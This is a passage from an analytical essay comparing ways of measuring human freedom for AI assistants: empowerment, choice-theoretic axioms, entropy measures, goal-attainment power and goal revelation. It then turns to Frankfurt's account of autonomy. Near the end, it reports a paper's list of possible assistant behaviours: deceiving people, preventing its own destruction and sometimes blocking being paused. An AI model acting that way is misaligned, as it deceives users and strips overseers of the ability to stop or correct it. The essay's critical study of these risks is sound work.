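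Suppose the man has three yes-or-no decisions to make this hour, and the model records the result of each. He can bring about 2³ = 8 states, so he has 3 bits of empowerment, one more than the person in the hallway with four doors. Suppose the woman can reach 64 places on the island by nightfall, and the animal will kill her at 48 of them. If every death counts as the same state, she has 17 possible outcomes, 16 places where she survives and one death, which gives her log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits. Without the animal she would have 6 bits.

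Each score is lower than an ordinary person's would be in the same model, as it should be. Someone outside the pit, for example, has all of the man's choices and many more. But the woman would also have 4.09 bits if she were choosing among 17 picnic spots, and the calculation has no threshold for an adequate range of options. The closed-loop form, which counts whole paths, gives an even stranger result for the man. If he makes the same three decisions about naps, meals and his ear afresh every hour, he has 48 bits over a 16-hour day.

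### Why three axioms lead to counting

Economists have studied the range of options under the name "freedom of choice". They compare *opportunity sets*, the sets of options open to people at a given moment. The standard approach values a set by its best option. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates the problem with this approach using the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favorite occupation is civil engineering. The approach counts Jill as equally well off whether civil engineering is the only job open to her or she picks it from a wide range of attractive jobs. The economist Amartya Sen and others thought that the wider range gives her something extra, and there is a large literature on how to measure it.

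Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing sets:

1. *No choice:* any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
2. *Monotonicity:* a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. *Independence:* adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, does not change how they rank.

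They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is ranking sets by their number of options. The proof also assumes that if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, and B at least as much as set C, then A offers at least as much as C.

The rooms off the hallway illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, {library} and {office} offer equal freedom. Adding the kitchen to both keeps them equal, so {library, kitchen} ties with {office, kitchen}. In the same way, {kitchen} ties with {garden}, and adding the office to both shows that {office, kitchen} ties with {office, garden}. Therefore {library, kitchen} ties with {office, garden}, although the two sets have no room in common. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of equal size tie. For sets of different sizes, monotonicity ranks {kitchen, office} above {kitchen}. Adding the library to both ranks a set of three rooms above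 a set of two, and adding more rooms extends the ranking to larger sets.

In a world without chance, empowerment ranks sets of reachable states exactly as counting does, because it is the logarithm of the count. This supports using empowerment when an assistant cannot tell good options from bad ones, since such an assistant has a reason to accept the axioms, and anyone who accepts them must rank sets by size. Foster suggests reading the theorem this way, as an answer to how to measure freedom with very little information. But he adds that once the person's preferences are available, defenders of the first axiom have to explain why a measure should disregard them. Assistants that can hold a conversation often have this information.

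Foster also tested how much each axiom contributes. If the axioms require only that an extra option never reduces freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. Also dropping the part of the third axiom about removing options allows rankings that count options up to some ceiling and ignore the rest. The first axiom, which makes the nature of the options irrelevant, therefore contributes the most.

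*Do we have too much choice* lists Raz among several theorists who hold, or seem to assume, that expanding choice is an important goal only up to some level, which would fit his idea of an adequate range of options. Empowerment has no such limit. A second option adds 1 bit and a hundred-and-first adds only 0.014 bits, but every new option adds something, so an assistant maximizing empowerment would always have a reason to add more. Wall, in *Autonomy and options*, argues that people should think about the best range of options rather than an adequate one. But he does not simply favor more options, since he thinks an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side that conflicts with the constant upheaval of markets.

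### Measures based on what people choose

Counting options assumes that people get whatever they pick, and it doesn't measure what they do pick. *The nature and measurement of freedom* (Suppes, 1996) proposed measuring the freedom of a set of options by the entropy of the proportions in which people actually choose them. Measured this way by popular vote, the freest American presidential elections were those of 1860 and 1912, which each had several strong candidates and an entropy of 1.87 bits. The least free was Lyndon Johnson's victory in 1964, at 0.98 bits. When people choose evenly among n options, the entropy is log₂ n, which equals the empowerment of someone who can pick any of them. Uneven choices lower the entropy.

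If a candidate wins 90% to 10% after an open campaign, the score falls to 0.47 bits, although the voters were free to choose otherwise. Suppes granted that this objection has some force, but he expected a free process to rarely produce very lopsided results. That may be reasonable for elections, but it is much less so for individuals. If a person orders the same breakfast every day from a long menu, the entropy of their choices is zero. Empowerment avoids the problem by taking the maximum over all the ways a person could choose.

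Suppes thought that unpredictability was the surest sign of individual autonomy in economic and political choices. Regina is a counterexample, since people who know what she has decided can predict what she will do. It is easy to confuse being unpredictable with being self-governing. *The Application of Entropy to the Measurement of Social and Economic Freedom*, which also borrows its mathematics from information theory, remarks that unpredictability is often allowed to "pass under the sacred name of liberty".

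Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, proposes the measure closest to empowerment. He imagines a policy maker who must choose among institutions without knowing what the people in them want, only how they are likely to act. He derives a score from six axioms. The score combines the value the policy maker places on the outcomes with the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes. If people fully control their outcomes, the mutual information becomes Suppes's entropy, and if they also choose evenly among those outcomes, it becomes the logarithm of the number of outcomes. The mutual information is closely related to effective empowerment because it averages the same logarithm of a ratio of probabilities that served as the assistant's reward in the Overcooked experiments.

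His main example is the segregated bus system in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. Drivers often made Black passengers give up their seats to white passengers, and those who refused faced arrest. Suppose half of all passengers end up standing and half sitting. If each passenger's own choice decides this, the choice carries 1 bit of information about the outcome. If race alone decides it, the choice carries none, even though the outcomes are just as varied. Measures based on mutual information capture this difference, which counting the different outcomes would miss.

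The example also shows a problem with taking the maximum. A Black passenger could refuse to stand, as Rosa Parks did in 1955, and go to jail. Jail and standing are different states, so these two actions give the passenger 1 bit of empowerment, however much courage refusing takes. But if only one passenger in a thousand refuses, the mutual information for actual behavior is about 0.01 bits, which seems a better description of how much freedom the system offered. Rommeswinkel uses behavior partly for this reason. However, if 999 diners in a thousand order the soup because it is delicious, the figure is also about 0.01 bits, so a measure based on behavior doesn't distinguish choices made under threat from choices made by preference.

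### Bad options and near-duplicates

Sen objected that if freedom is measured by counting options, three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. The objection applies to empowerment, which gives four bare cells the same score as four pleasant rooms. One reply is that Sen was describing how good the options are, and that "freedom of choice" refers to something else. There is now some evidence on how people use the phrase.

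In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare insurance plans for two imaginary patients. Each plan let the patient choose from a short list of hospitals for a minor operation, and each hospital had percentage ratings for staff and comfort. Participants said which patient had more freedom of choice and, all things considered, which had the better plan. The table shows how many favored the plan with more hospitals.

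| Comparison | Larger plan offers more freedom | Larger plan is better overall |
|---|---|---|
| Two hospitals, or the same two plus a clearly different one | 75.3% | 59.5% |
| Two hospitals, or the same two plus a near-duplicate | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| Two hospitals, or the same two plus a very bad one | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| One very good hospital, or three much worse ones | 68.5% | 15.9% |

For 68% of participants, the answers about freedom best fitted a rule that puts the number of options first. Only 16% judged the plans overall in this way. Still, many participants valued freedom for its own sake. Participants sometimes thought that one plan offered more freedom but that the other had a hospital at least as good as any in the first. In 48% of these cases, they still rated the plan with more freedom as better overall.

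These results support the claim that empowerment measures something many people call freedom of choice. The support is weakest for the first axiom. When each patient had a single hospital and one hospital was clearly better, 55% of participants said that both patients had the same freedom, but 42% said that the patient with the better hospital had more. Participants also compared lists of at most three hospitals and were told that the choice would not affect the patients' health. People might answer differently about jobs or marriages, where a bad option has worse consequences.

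Philosophers disagree about whether to leave bad options out of the count. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of the good and that bad options add nothing to its value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds the second claim too strong, and Wall argues that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. A customs officer who could take bribes but never does shows a commitment to honesty that he couldn't show if nobody could bribe him.

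Near-duplicates raise a different problem. Raz observed that a choice among hundreds of identical houses offers very little compared with a choice between a city apartment and a house in the suburbs. Empowerment disregards exact duplicates, such as two doors to the same room, but it counts two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper as two if the model's states include the wallpaper. Suppes faced this problem with an election between two candidates who hold identical positions. He proposed listing the yes-or-no properties that matter to voters, so that m properties give 2ᵐ possible types of candidate, and computing the entropy over types instead of individuals. Two identical candidates then give 0 bits however evenly the votes divide.

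Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a ranking that takes similarity into account. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that three axioms determine this ranking, one of which is again that all single-option sets offer equal freedom. The ranking therefore deals with duplicates but not with bad options, since a person who can have only a rotten apple still counts as having as much freedom as a person who can have only a fresh one.

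An assistant could account for diversity by using a coarser description of the world, in which trivially different situations count as one state. Somebody then has to decide which differences are trivial. Rommeswinkel, following the economist Robert Sugden, points out that every measure of freedom depends on how one divides up the outcomes, and he treats the division as a moral decision. In his model of an economy with income tax, for example, freedom can concern how much people consume, how much they work, or the combination, and different definitions lead to different policy aims. For the lawyer who wants to join a religious order, much depends on whether the model treats all the days of a monastic life as one state or as thousands, and a novice might find great variety in days that look the same to an engineer.

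### Options that leave people worse off

Gerald Dworkin's *Is more choice better than less?* (1982) disputes the reasoning behind the second axiom, monotonicity, which seems the safest of the three because a person can always turn down an option they don't want. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarizes the simplest form of this reasoning as the assumption that an unwanted option leaves a person no worse off and a wanted one makes them better off. Dworkin replied that having an option changes a person's situation even if they turn it down. They may have to spend time finding out about it. Others can hold them responsible for the result, as when a new medical test turns what used to be bad luck into something parents could have prevented. Others can also pressure them to choose a certain way, which would be pointless if they had no choice.

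J. David Velleman developed a related argument in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). A person who receives a dinner invitation can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent by default. Velleman applied this to assisted dying. A patient with no right to ask for death is alive by default, and nobody expects them to justify it. Once the patient has that right, staying alive becomes a choice, and relatives or doctors may expect reasons for it. A patient might rationally want to go on living and also wish they had never been given the choice.

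Velleman's argument does not strictly contradict monotonicity. The axiom applies only when one set of options contains everything in the other, and the invitation removes one option (staying home without having declined) while adding two others. A defender of counting options can say that the person is worse off because their options changed. This reply preserves the axiom, but it does not defend maximizing empowerment as an objective. The evening had one possible outcome before the invitation and has two afterward, so the person's empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would therefore arrange the invitation, even if the person would rather not be invited.

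Some participants in the hospital survey seem to have had a similar worry. When the larger plan added a very bad hospital, 27.6% said the smaller plan was better overall, slightly more than favored the larger one. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that these participants feared the patient would choose the bad hospital by mistake. This danger is more ordinary than the one Velleman described, and an assistant could reduce it by explaining the choices clearly or recommending against the worst of them. But advice does little to relieve a patient of the need to justify staying alive, which was Velleman's concern.

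### What it is worth to keep an option

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter offers a general reply to the objections about bad and pointless options. He argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things one is free to do. Money is similar, since people are glad to have more of it without knowing what they will spend it on. People are often ignorant or mistaken about what will matter to them, so they have reason to want freedom in general, including the freedom to do things that look worthless today.

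Carter (2004) also distinguishes freedom from freedom of choice and suggests that the distinction solves the problems raised by Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. One way to apply it is to say that people with a single option have no choice, whatever the option is, but one of them may still be free to do more than another. The first axiom is then plausible for freedom of choice but implausible for freedom. Empowerment matches freedom of choice in this respect, because it is always zero when only one state is reachable.

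Carter's argument gives an assistant a reason to place some value on options even when it cannot see their point. The argument doesn't establish how much value, and valuing options doesn't rule out giving some up, just as people who value money in general still spend it. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) derives a paradox from five conditions that he argues should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. If options are valuable instead because people don't know what they will want, it should be possible to calculate that value, and economists have a standard way of doing so.

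Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose an opportunity set now and one item from it later. They consider a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and they may prefer two sets combined to either one separately. Kreps showed that one can explain such choices as those of a person who is uncertain about their future tastes. Ahn and Sarver (2021) give the example of someone who does not know whether they will want salad or steak for dinner and would like both to be available. Sadowski sets out the formula for the value of a set M:

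V(M) = Σ μ(s) max uₛ(x),

where s is a possible future taste, μ(s) is its probability, and uₛ(x) is how much someone with that taste would value item x. The maximum is over the items in M. In words, one finds the best item in the set for each taste the person might turn out to have, and averages the results.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want A or B tomorrow, and that the wanted item is worth 1 and the other 0. If both are available, the person will get what they want, so the set of options is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If only A is available, the set is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so keeping B adds 0.5. If the person already knows they will want A, both sets are worth 1 and keeping B adds 0. But empowerment is 1 bit with both items and 0 bits with A alone, whether or not the person knows which they will want.

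In this example, the gain from keeping B equals the probability of wanting it. If that probability is one in ten, the gain is 0.1, and it would be a mistake to give up 0.2 in value to keep B available. Kreps's formula also avoids the earlier objections. Adding an item C that nobody could want raises empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits but doesn't raise the value of the set. Adding a duplicate of A doesn't raise the set's value either.

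Empowerment does better when the assistant knows nothing about the person's tastes. Foster notes that a method proposed by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which averages the best outcome over possible tastes, can reduce to counting options when every ranking of them is equally likely. For example, when rooms have random values, as in the example used to explain POWER, the average value of the best room rises with every room added. But these gains aren't proportional to the gains in empowerment. A second room adds 1/6 to the average and a fourth adds 1/20, a ratio of about 3.3, while the ratio in bits is about 2.4. An assistant using empowerment to weigh another room against the cost of providing it could therefore choose wrongly, even if it ranks sets of rooms correctly.

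A defender of empowerment could say that people are rarely as sure of their tastes as they think. Ahn and Sarver's model allows for people who completely overlook tastes that they later turn out to have. If the lawyer has failed to imagine how much she will miss her work, she is more likely to want to return than she believes, and she has a good reason to keep her license for a while. But her empowerment does not depend on how likely she is to want to return. The license adds the same number of bits whether that chance is one in two or one in a thousand. To tell these cases apart, an assistant would need a list of what she might come to want and some idea of how likely each one is.

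## The case for counting goals a person can attain instead of states they can reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* bases goal-attainment power on a list of things a person might want and how reliably they would get each one if they tried. The measure ignores how likely the person is to want each thing. It draws on Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. A library card, for example, does little for someone who can't read. The paper regards attaining goals as a key part of power and objects that empowerment has no clear interpretation in those terms.

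An assistant using this measure needs the list of goals, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of how the person would behave when pursuing each goal. It never tries to infer what the person wants. The paper's working hypothesis is that such an assistant could be useful as well as safe.

### From attainable goals to bits

A goal here is a set of states. "Being in the library" covers every state in which the person is in the library, whatever the wallpaper looks like, so near-duplicate rooms add nothing unless someone lists the wallpaper as a goal. Let C(g) be the probability that the person would reach goal g, discounted for delay. It equals 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise, it is a discount factor slightly below 1 multiplied by the average of C(g) over the states that might come next. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that the person is sure to reach in ten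 steps has a C of 0.90. Goal-attainment power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1.

If we ignore delay and the person can attain any of k goals for certain, every term is 1 and the power is log₂ k. The hallway with four reliable doors gives 2 bits, as before, if the goals are the four rooms. The measures differ once chance is involved. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, one leading to the library or the kitchen and the other to the office or the garden. Two reliable doors would give 1 bit on both measures. The coin tosses also give 1 bit of empowerment, because choosing a coin rules out half the rooms, but with ζ equal to 2 their goal-attainment power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The lower value seems right, since the person can't count on getting to any particular room.

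The paper derives the formula for combining goals from seven axioms. Four of them imply that one must add up a separate term for each goal:

- Only the attainability of the goals matters, not which goals they are.
- Power changes smoothly with attainability, and making any goal more attainable increases it.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher.
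- Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.

Under a further axiom, discounting every goal for delay by the same factor must not change how situations rank, so each term has to be C(g) raised to some power. Another axiom requires that a person's power in two unrelated activities add up, which is why the formula uses a logarithm. The paper derives C(g) itself less fully. Its axioms leave several formulas open, and it chooses the simplest, which it calls a pragmatic choice.

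The remaining axiom, a preference for reliability, is more debatable. Under this axiom, power increases when a goal that is already more attainable becomes even more so while a less attainable one becomes less so. Suppose someone has an even chance of succeeding as a baker or as a musician, whichever they try. With ζ equal to 2, their score is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. (Scores can be negative if the person's present situation fulfills none of the listed goals.) If they become certain to succeed as a baker and certain to fail as a musician, the score rises to 0 bits. An assistant using this score would count the change as an improvement even if the person had never wanted to bake.

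### Shorter menus for people who make mistakes

The measure's main practical advantage is that it allows for human error. Suppose an assistant can offer any number of options, k, each of which fulfills a different goal. The person wants one of them, which is worth 1 to them, while the others are worth 0. They choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, at a rate β, so their chance of picking the one they want is

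e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

A longer menu contains more goals but makes each of them less attainable. *A Fair Objective* shows that goal-attainment power is greatest when the number of options, k, is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). The table shows the calculation for β = 2 and ζ = 2, where the best menu has six options.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one wanted | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
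|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Because this assistant accounts for what people know and get wrong, it eventually stops adding options, unlike one that maximizes empowerment. This partly addresses the worry in the hospital survey about choosing a bad hospital by mistake. Accounting for people's knowledge and mistakes also gives the assistant reasons to ask for confirmation and to make binding commitments about its own behavior.

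The best menu is still surprisingly long. When ζ is 2, substituting the formula for k into the formula for the person's chance of success gives a chance only slightly above one half. A careful person with a β of 5 makes the right choice between two options 99.3% of the time, but the assistant would offer them about 147 options, and they would choose wrongly in almost half of cases. With ζ at 10, they would get about 16 options and succeed about 91% of the time.

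The choice of ζ therefore determines how many mistakes the assistant will accept in return for variety. The paper's main argument for setting ζ to 2 is symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will scores log₂ k bits. If chance alone picks the outcome, with equal probabilities, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. Complete helplessness is then as far below zero as complete control is above it. This symmetry has nothing to do with how much people mind getting the wrong meal or the wrong operation.

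Allowing for error also lets the measure reflect self-control, one of the usual conditions of autonomy. Impulsive Willy has as much empowerment as resolute Regina. But if the assistant's model of him includes his lapses, he has less goal-attainment power, because he would fail at goals that she would reach. The assistant could then increase his power by helping him stick to his decisions.

### One person's power and everyone else's

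Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version of the measure by training a robot in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way. An assistant maximizing empowerment would have had the same reasons to do this, because opening the door adds reachable squares. The test shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior, but not that it works better than empowerment.

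The 2026 version also says how to weigh several people's power against each other, which matters because assistants that raised one user's empowerment often reduced a bystander's. If person i has Iᵢ bits, the group's score is

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIᵢ),

where ξ (xi) controls how strongly the score favors those with least power. Suppose ξ is 1, and a user and a bystander have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the assistant takes away the bystander's last choice, the bystander's term alone becomes 1, so no gain for the user can make up for the loss. With larger numbers of options, trades are possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that giving someone two extra options can compensate for taking one from another person who had equally many. If the recipient started with twice as many options, it takes five.

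This protects bystanders better than adding up everyone's empowerment, but the protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. With ξ still at 1, an assistant could justify taking away one person's last choice by raising two other people from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each. Setting ξ to 2 prevents such a trade for up to three beneficiaries. Most people would want to know whose choice it was and what it concerned before accepting any fixed number.

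### How attaining goals relates to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, one of whom co-invented goal-attainment power, prove that this measure has a one-way connection to empowerment. They connect the two through a quantity they call *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the path that events then take. This is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal by watching. If a person is equally likely to want any of four rooms and always walks straight to the one they want, goal revelation is 2 bits. It is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever they want.

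The theorem is a chain of inequalities:

minimum implied by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual actions to the path ≤ empowerment.

The first inequality comes from imagining an onlooker who guesses the person's goal by seeing which one comes true. Assume that all N goals are equally likely, that no path fulfills two of them, and that none holds at the start. If people usually attain the goal they are pursuing, the onlooker will usually guess correctly. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a minimum amount of information. If the onlooker is wrong with probability e, goal revelation is at least

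log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With two goals and a 90% success rate, the minimum is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The minimum increases with goal-attainment power and reaches log₂ N, the most that anyone could learn, when the person can attain every goal for certain.

The next inequality holds because a person's goal affects the world only through their actions, so watching events can't reveal more about the goal than those actions convey. Since people react to what happens, the proof uses *directed information*, a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of actions on later events. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over possible ways of behaving, including the way the person actually behaves.

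A person who can reliably attain many different goals must have substantial empowerment, but a person with a high empowerment score may be unable to attain any of the goals being counted.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues demonstrate this with an environment like a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person has three steps, and each possible goal is to enter one of the four rooms. The assistant can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or open the doors and disable the switches.

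If the switches work, trying a door does nothing, so at each of the three steps the person can flip any of the seven switches or wait. That makes eight distinguishable actions per step and 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work, doors locked | Doors open, switches disabled |
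|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals the person can attain | None | All four |

An assistant maximizing empowerment would lock the doors, and more switches or steps would strengthen that preference without limit. It would also lock them under the original definition, which counts only final states instead of whole paths. With the doors locked, the person can produce 64 patterns of switches in three steps, which gives 6 bits. With the doors open, they can end up in five places, which gives 2.32 bits.

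The example is artificial, but software can present people with a similar trade-off. An app might let its users adjust hundreds of display settings but give them no way to close their account. A defender of empowerment could reply that the modeler should have left the switches out of the description of the world. That would solve the problem, but deciding which differences to leave out requires a view about what people might care about, which amounts to a list of goals.

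Effective empowerment does better here because it depends on what people actually do. It is zero for someone who keeps trying the locked doors, since their actions have no effect. With the doors open, it is 2 bits for someone equally likely to want each room. The toggle board is therefore an objection to maximizing over all possible behavior, not to information-theoretic measures in general. But effective empowerment would also rise if the person started flipping switches at random out of boredom, even though this would bring them no closer to any of the rooms.

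### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high even when a person never gets what they want. Suppose there are two goals, and a person attains whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the same failure occurs whichever goal they pursued. An onlooker can identify the goal nine times in ten and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to. The person never gets what they want, but an onlooker who knows about the swap can still work out the goal nine times in ten, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits.

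Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any number of goals and any reshuffling of them. An assistant that maximized goal revelation would have no reason to prefer a working interface to a scrambled one. Salge and Polani's stand-in for obedience had the same fault. Goal-attainment power detects the swap because it depends on whether the goal the person pursued is the one that came about. With ζ = 2, the working interface gives log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits, while the scrambled one leaves no terms to sum.

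The proof assumes that people keep behaving as they did before the swap. Anyone who noticed the swap would soon learn to press the other button, and their goal-attainment power would recover. The case is therefore most worrying where people rarely see the results of their decisions, as when they give instructions to a pension fund.

### How often the measures disagree

Both examples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states. In each state, a simulated person could take eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Any of the five outcomes could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce it.

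The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation. The attainment formula gives a lower bound on goal revelation, which averaged 0.274 bits and rises with goal-attainment power. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, while the state with the highest lower bound did in 41.8%. The table shows how closely the rankings of all 50 states matched, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

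| Pair of measures | Average rank agreement |
|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 |
| Goal revelation and the minimum implied by attainment | 0.619 |
| Empowerment and the minimum implied by attainment | 0.581 |

Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare the 57.8% figure to a coin flip. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. In environments like these, an assistant that used one measure in place of the other would rarely make a serious mistake.

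The rankings by empowerment and goal revelation may agree less in real environments than in the simulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the simulation contained nothing like the switches, because every outcome was somebody's possible goal, and nothing like the scrambled connections. Average agreement also fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Most real situations have far more outcomes than that, and people care about very few of the differences between them.

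Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using goal revelation to monitor an assistant rather than to train it. A developer could estimate from a system's logs how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how often they would have attained it by chance. With four goals, a 90% success rate and a 25% rate by chance, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. If the figure fell over several months, users might be losing influence. They warn that training an assistant to raise the figure would corrupt the measurement. The logs would have to record what each person was trying to do, and a developer who knew that could track the success rate instead. The success rate would be easier to interpret, because the guaranteed minimum for goal revelation is also above zero when people fail more often than chance would predict.

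### Who writes the list

Listing goals makes it possible to exclude trivial choices from the measure. The Man in the Pit had 48 bits over a day of naps and ear-scratching, but if the list contains only goals like having a career or raising a family, he can attain none of them. But the result then depends heavily on the list, and the axioms barely restrict it. The only requirement is that every state fulfill at least one goal.

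Every goal on the list counts equally, including those the person would find abhorrent. Someone who can reliably attain four goals has 2 bits, whether they cherish those goals or are horrified by them. Sen objected to the same feature in measures that count options, and his capability approach concerns lives that people have reason to value. *A Fair Objective* mentions a possible remedy, which is to weight each goal by the assistant's current belief that the person has it. Suppose one goal has a weight of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, and the person can attain all four. Losing the likely goal would lower the measure by about 5 bits, and losing one of the others would lower it by about 0.01. This is much closer to what people care about, but the assistant is guessing at goals again, and a confident wrong guess could do the same harm as before.

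How the list divides up goals also matters. Suppose it includes 50 legal specialties and joining a religious order as separate goals, and the lawyer could attain any of them. Losing the chance to join the order would lower her score by log₂(51/50), or about 0.03 bits. If the list treated practicing law as a single goal, the same loss would lower her score by a full bit. The paper proposes deriving such lists from large language models, using statistics about what people in general want, to avoid needing data about a particular individual. The most popular kinds of life would then probably get the most detailed entries. Someone's unusual goal might be missing altogether, in which case losing it would not change their score.

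An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that the list of goals could be badly chosen or manipulated, and considers treating every possible state as a goal instead. But then the toggle board again scores higher than the open doors. If all 64 patterns of switches are goals, then, ignoring delay, the working switches give 6 bits of goal-attainment power and the open doors give 2.32. In a world without chance or human error, the measure again reduces to counting reachable states.

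The other weak point is the model of the person. To calculate goal-attainment power, an assistant must predict how someone would pursue goals they may never have had, and the results apply to the real person only as far as those predictions are accurate. Errors can greatly change how many options the assistant offers. If it estimates that someone chooses correctly between two options 88% of the time, it will offer them six options, but if it estimates 73%, it will offer only two. A person whom the assistant underestimates will therefore get fewer choices, and so fewer chances to show that the estimate is too low.

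*A Fair Objective* also lists troubling things its assistant might do. It might deceive people about how others will behave, if false expectations would help them coordinate and attain more of their goals. It would probably prevent people from destroying it, and might sometimes prevent them from pausing it, since they could attain less without its help. The paper says it is unclear whether these behaviors are undesirable, because they would occur only when they increased people's total power. The deception, at least, is clearly a problem for autonomy. Raz's third condition was independence from manipulation, and manipulated people lack that independence even when the manipulation helps them reach their goals.

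None of this work presents a finished objective. *A Fair Objective* expects its measures to miss some important aspects of power, so its assistant only tends toward high-scoring actions instead of always taking the best one. The paper calls for independent experts to look for ways the approach could fail, including "wishful thinking" based on convenient but inaccurate models and lists of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself. They announced a companion paper on how an assistant could game its own list of goals, with a proposed fix, but it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

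Even with a perfect list and a perfect model, goal-attainment power would measure opportunity. It depends on what would happen if the person pursued each goal, and it treats the goal they actually have like any other. The lawyer could have the same score whether she was about to join the order after years of thought, had never considered it, or was staying in her job only because her family expected her to.

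## The case that autonomy is self-government and no measure of options captures it

Many philosophers would say that the lawyer who joins the order after years of thought governs her own life, while a colleague with the same options who stays in her job only to please her family may not. On their view, autonomy depends on how people relate to the motives they act on. They disagree about what this relation is, and every account of it faces serious objections. But the case against measures of options requires only that people with the same options can differ in how far they govern themselves.

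### Wanting to want

The most influential account begins with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know what craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and might sensibly make sure that he can't. A person has a *second-order volition* when they want a particular desire to be their will, as when a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him.

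Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates his craving, fights it and always loses. Frankfurt thinks this addict can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The "wanton" addict may be clever about getting the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would try to revive it. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely even though his will is not free. As T. M. Scanlon explains, it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on.

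Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his theory as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. They also inherited its main problem. If a first-order desire counts as a person's own only when a second-order desire backs it, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order one, and so on forever. John Locke made a similar complaint in the seventeenth century. In *Of Power*, he wrote that anyone who asks whether people can will what they will must suppose one will that determines another, and then a further will behind that.

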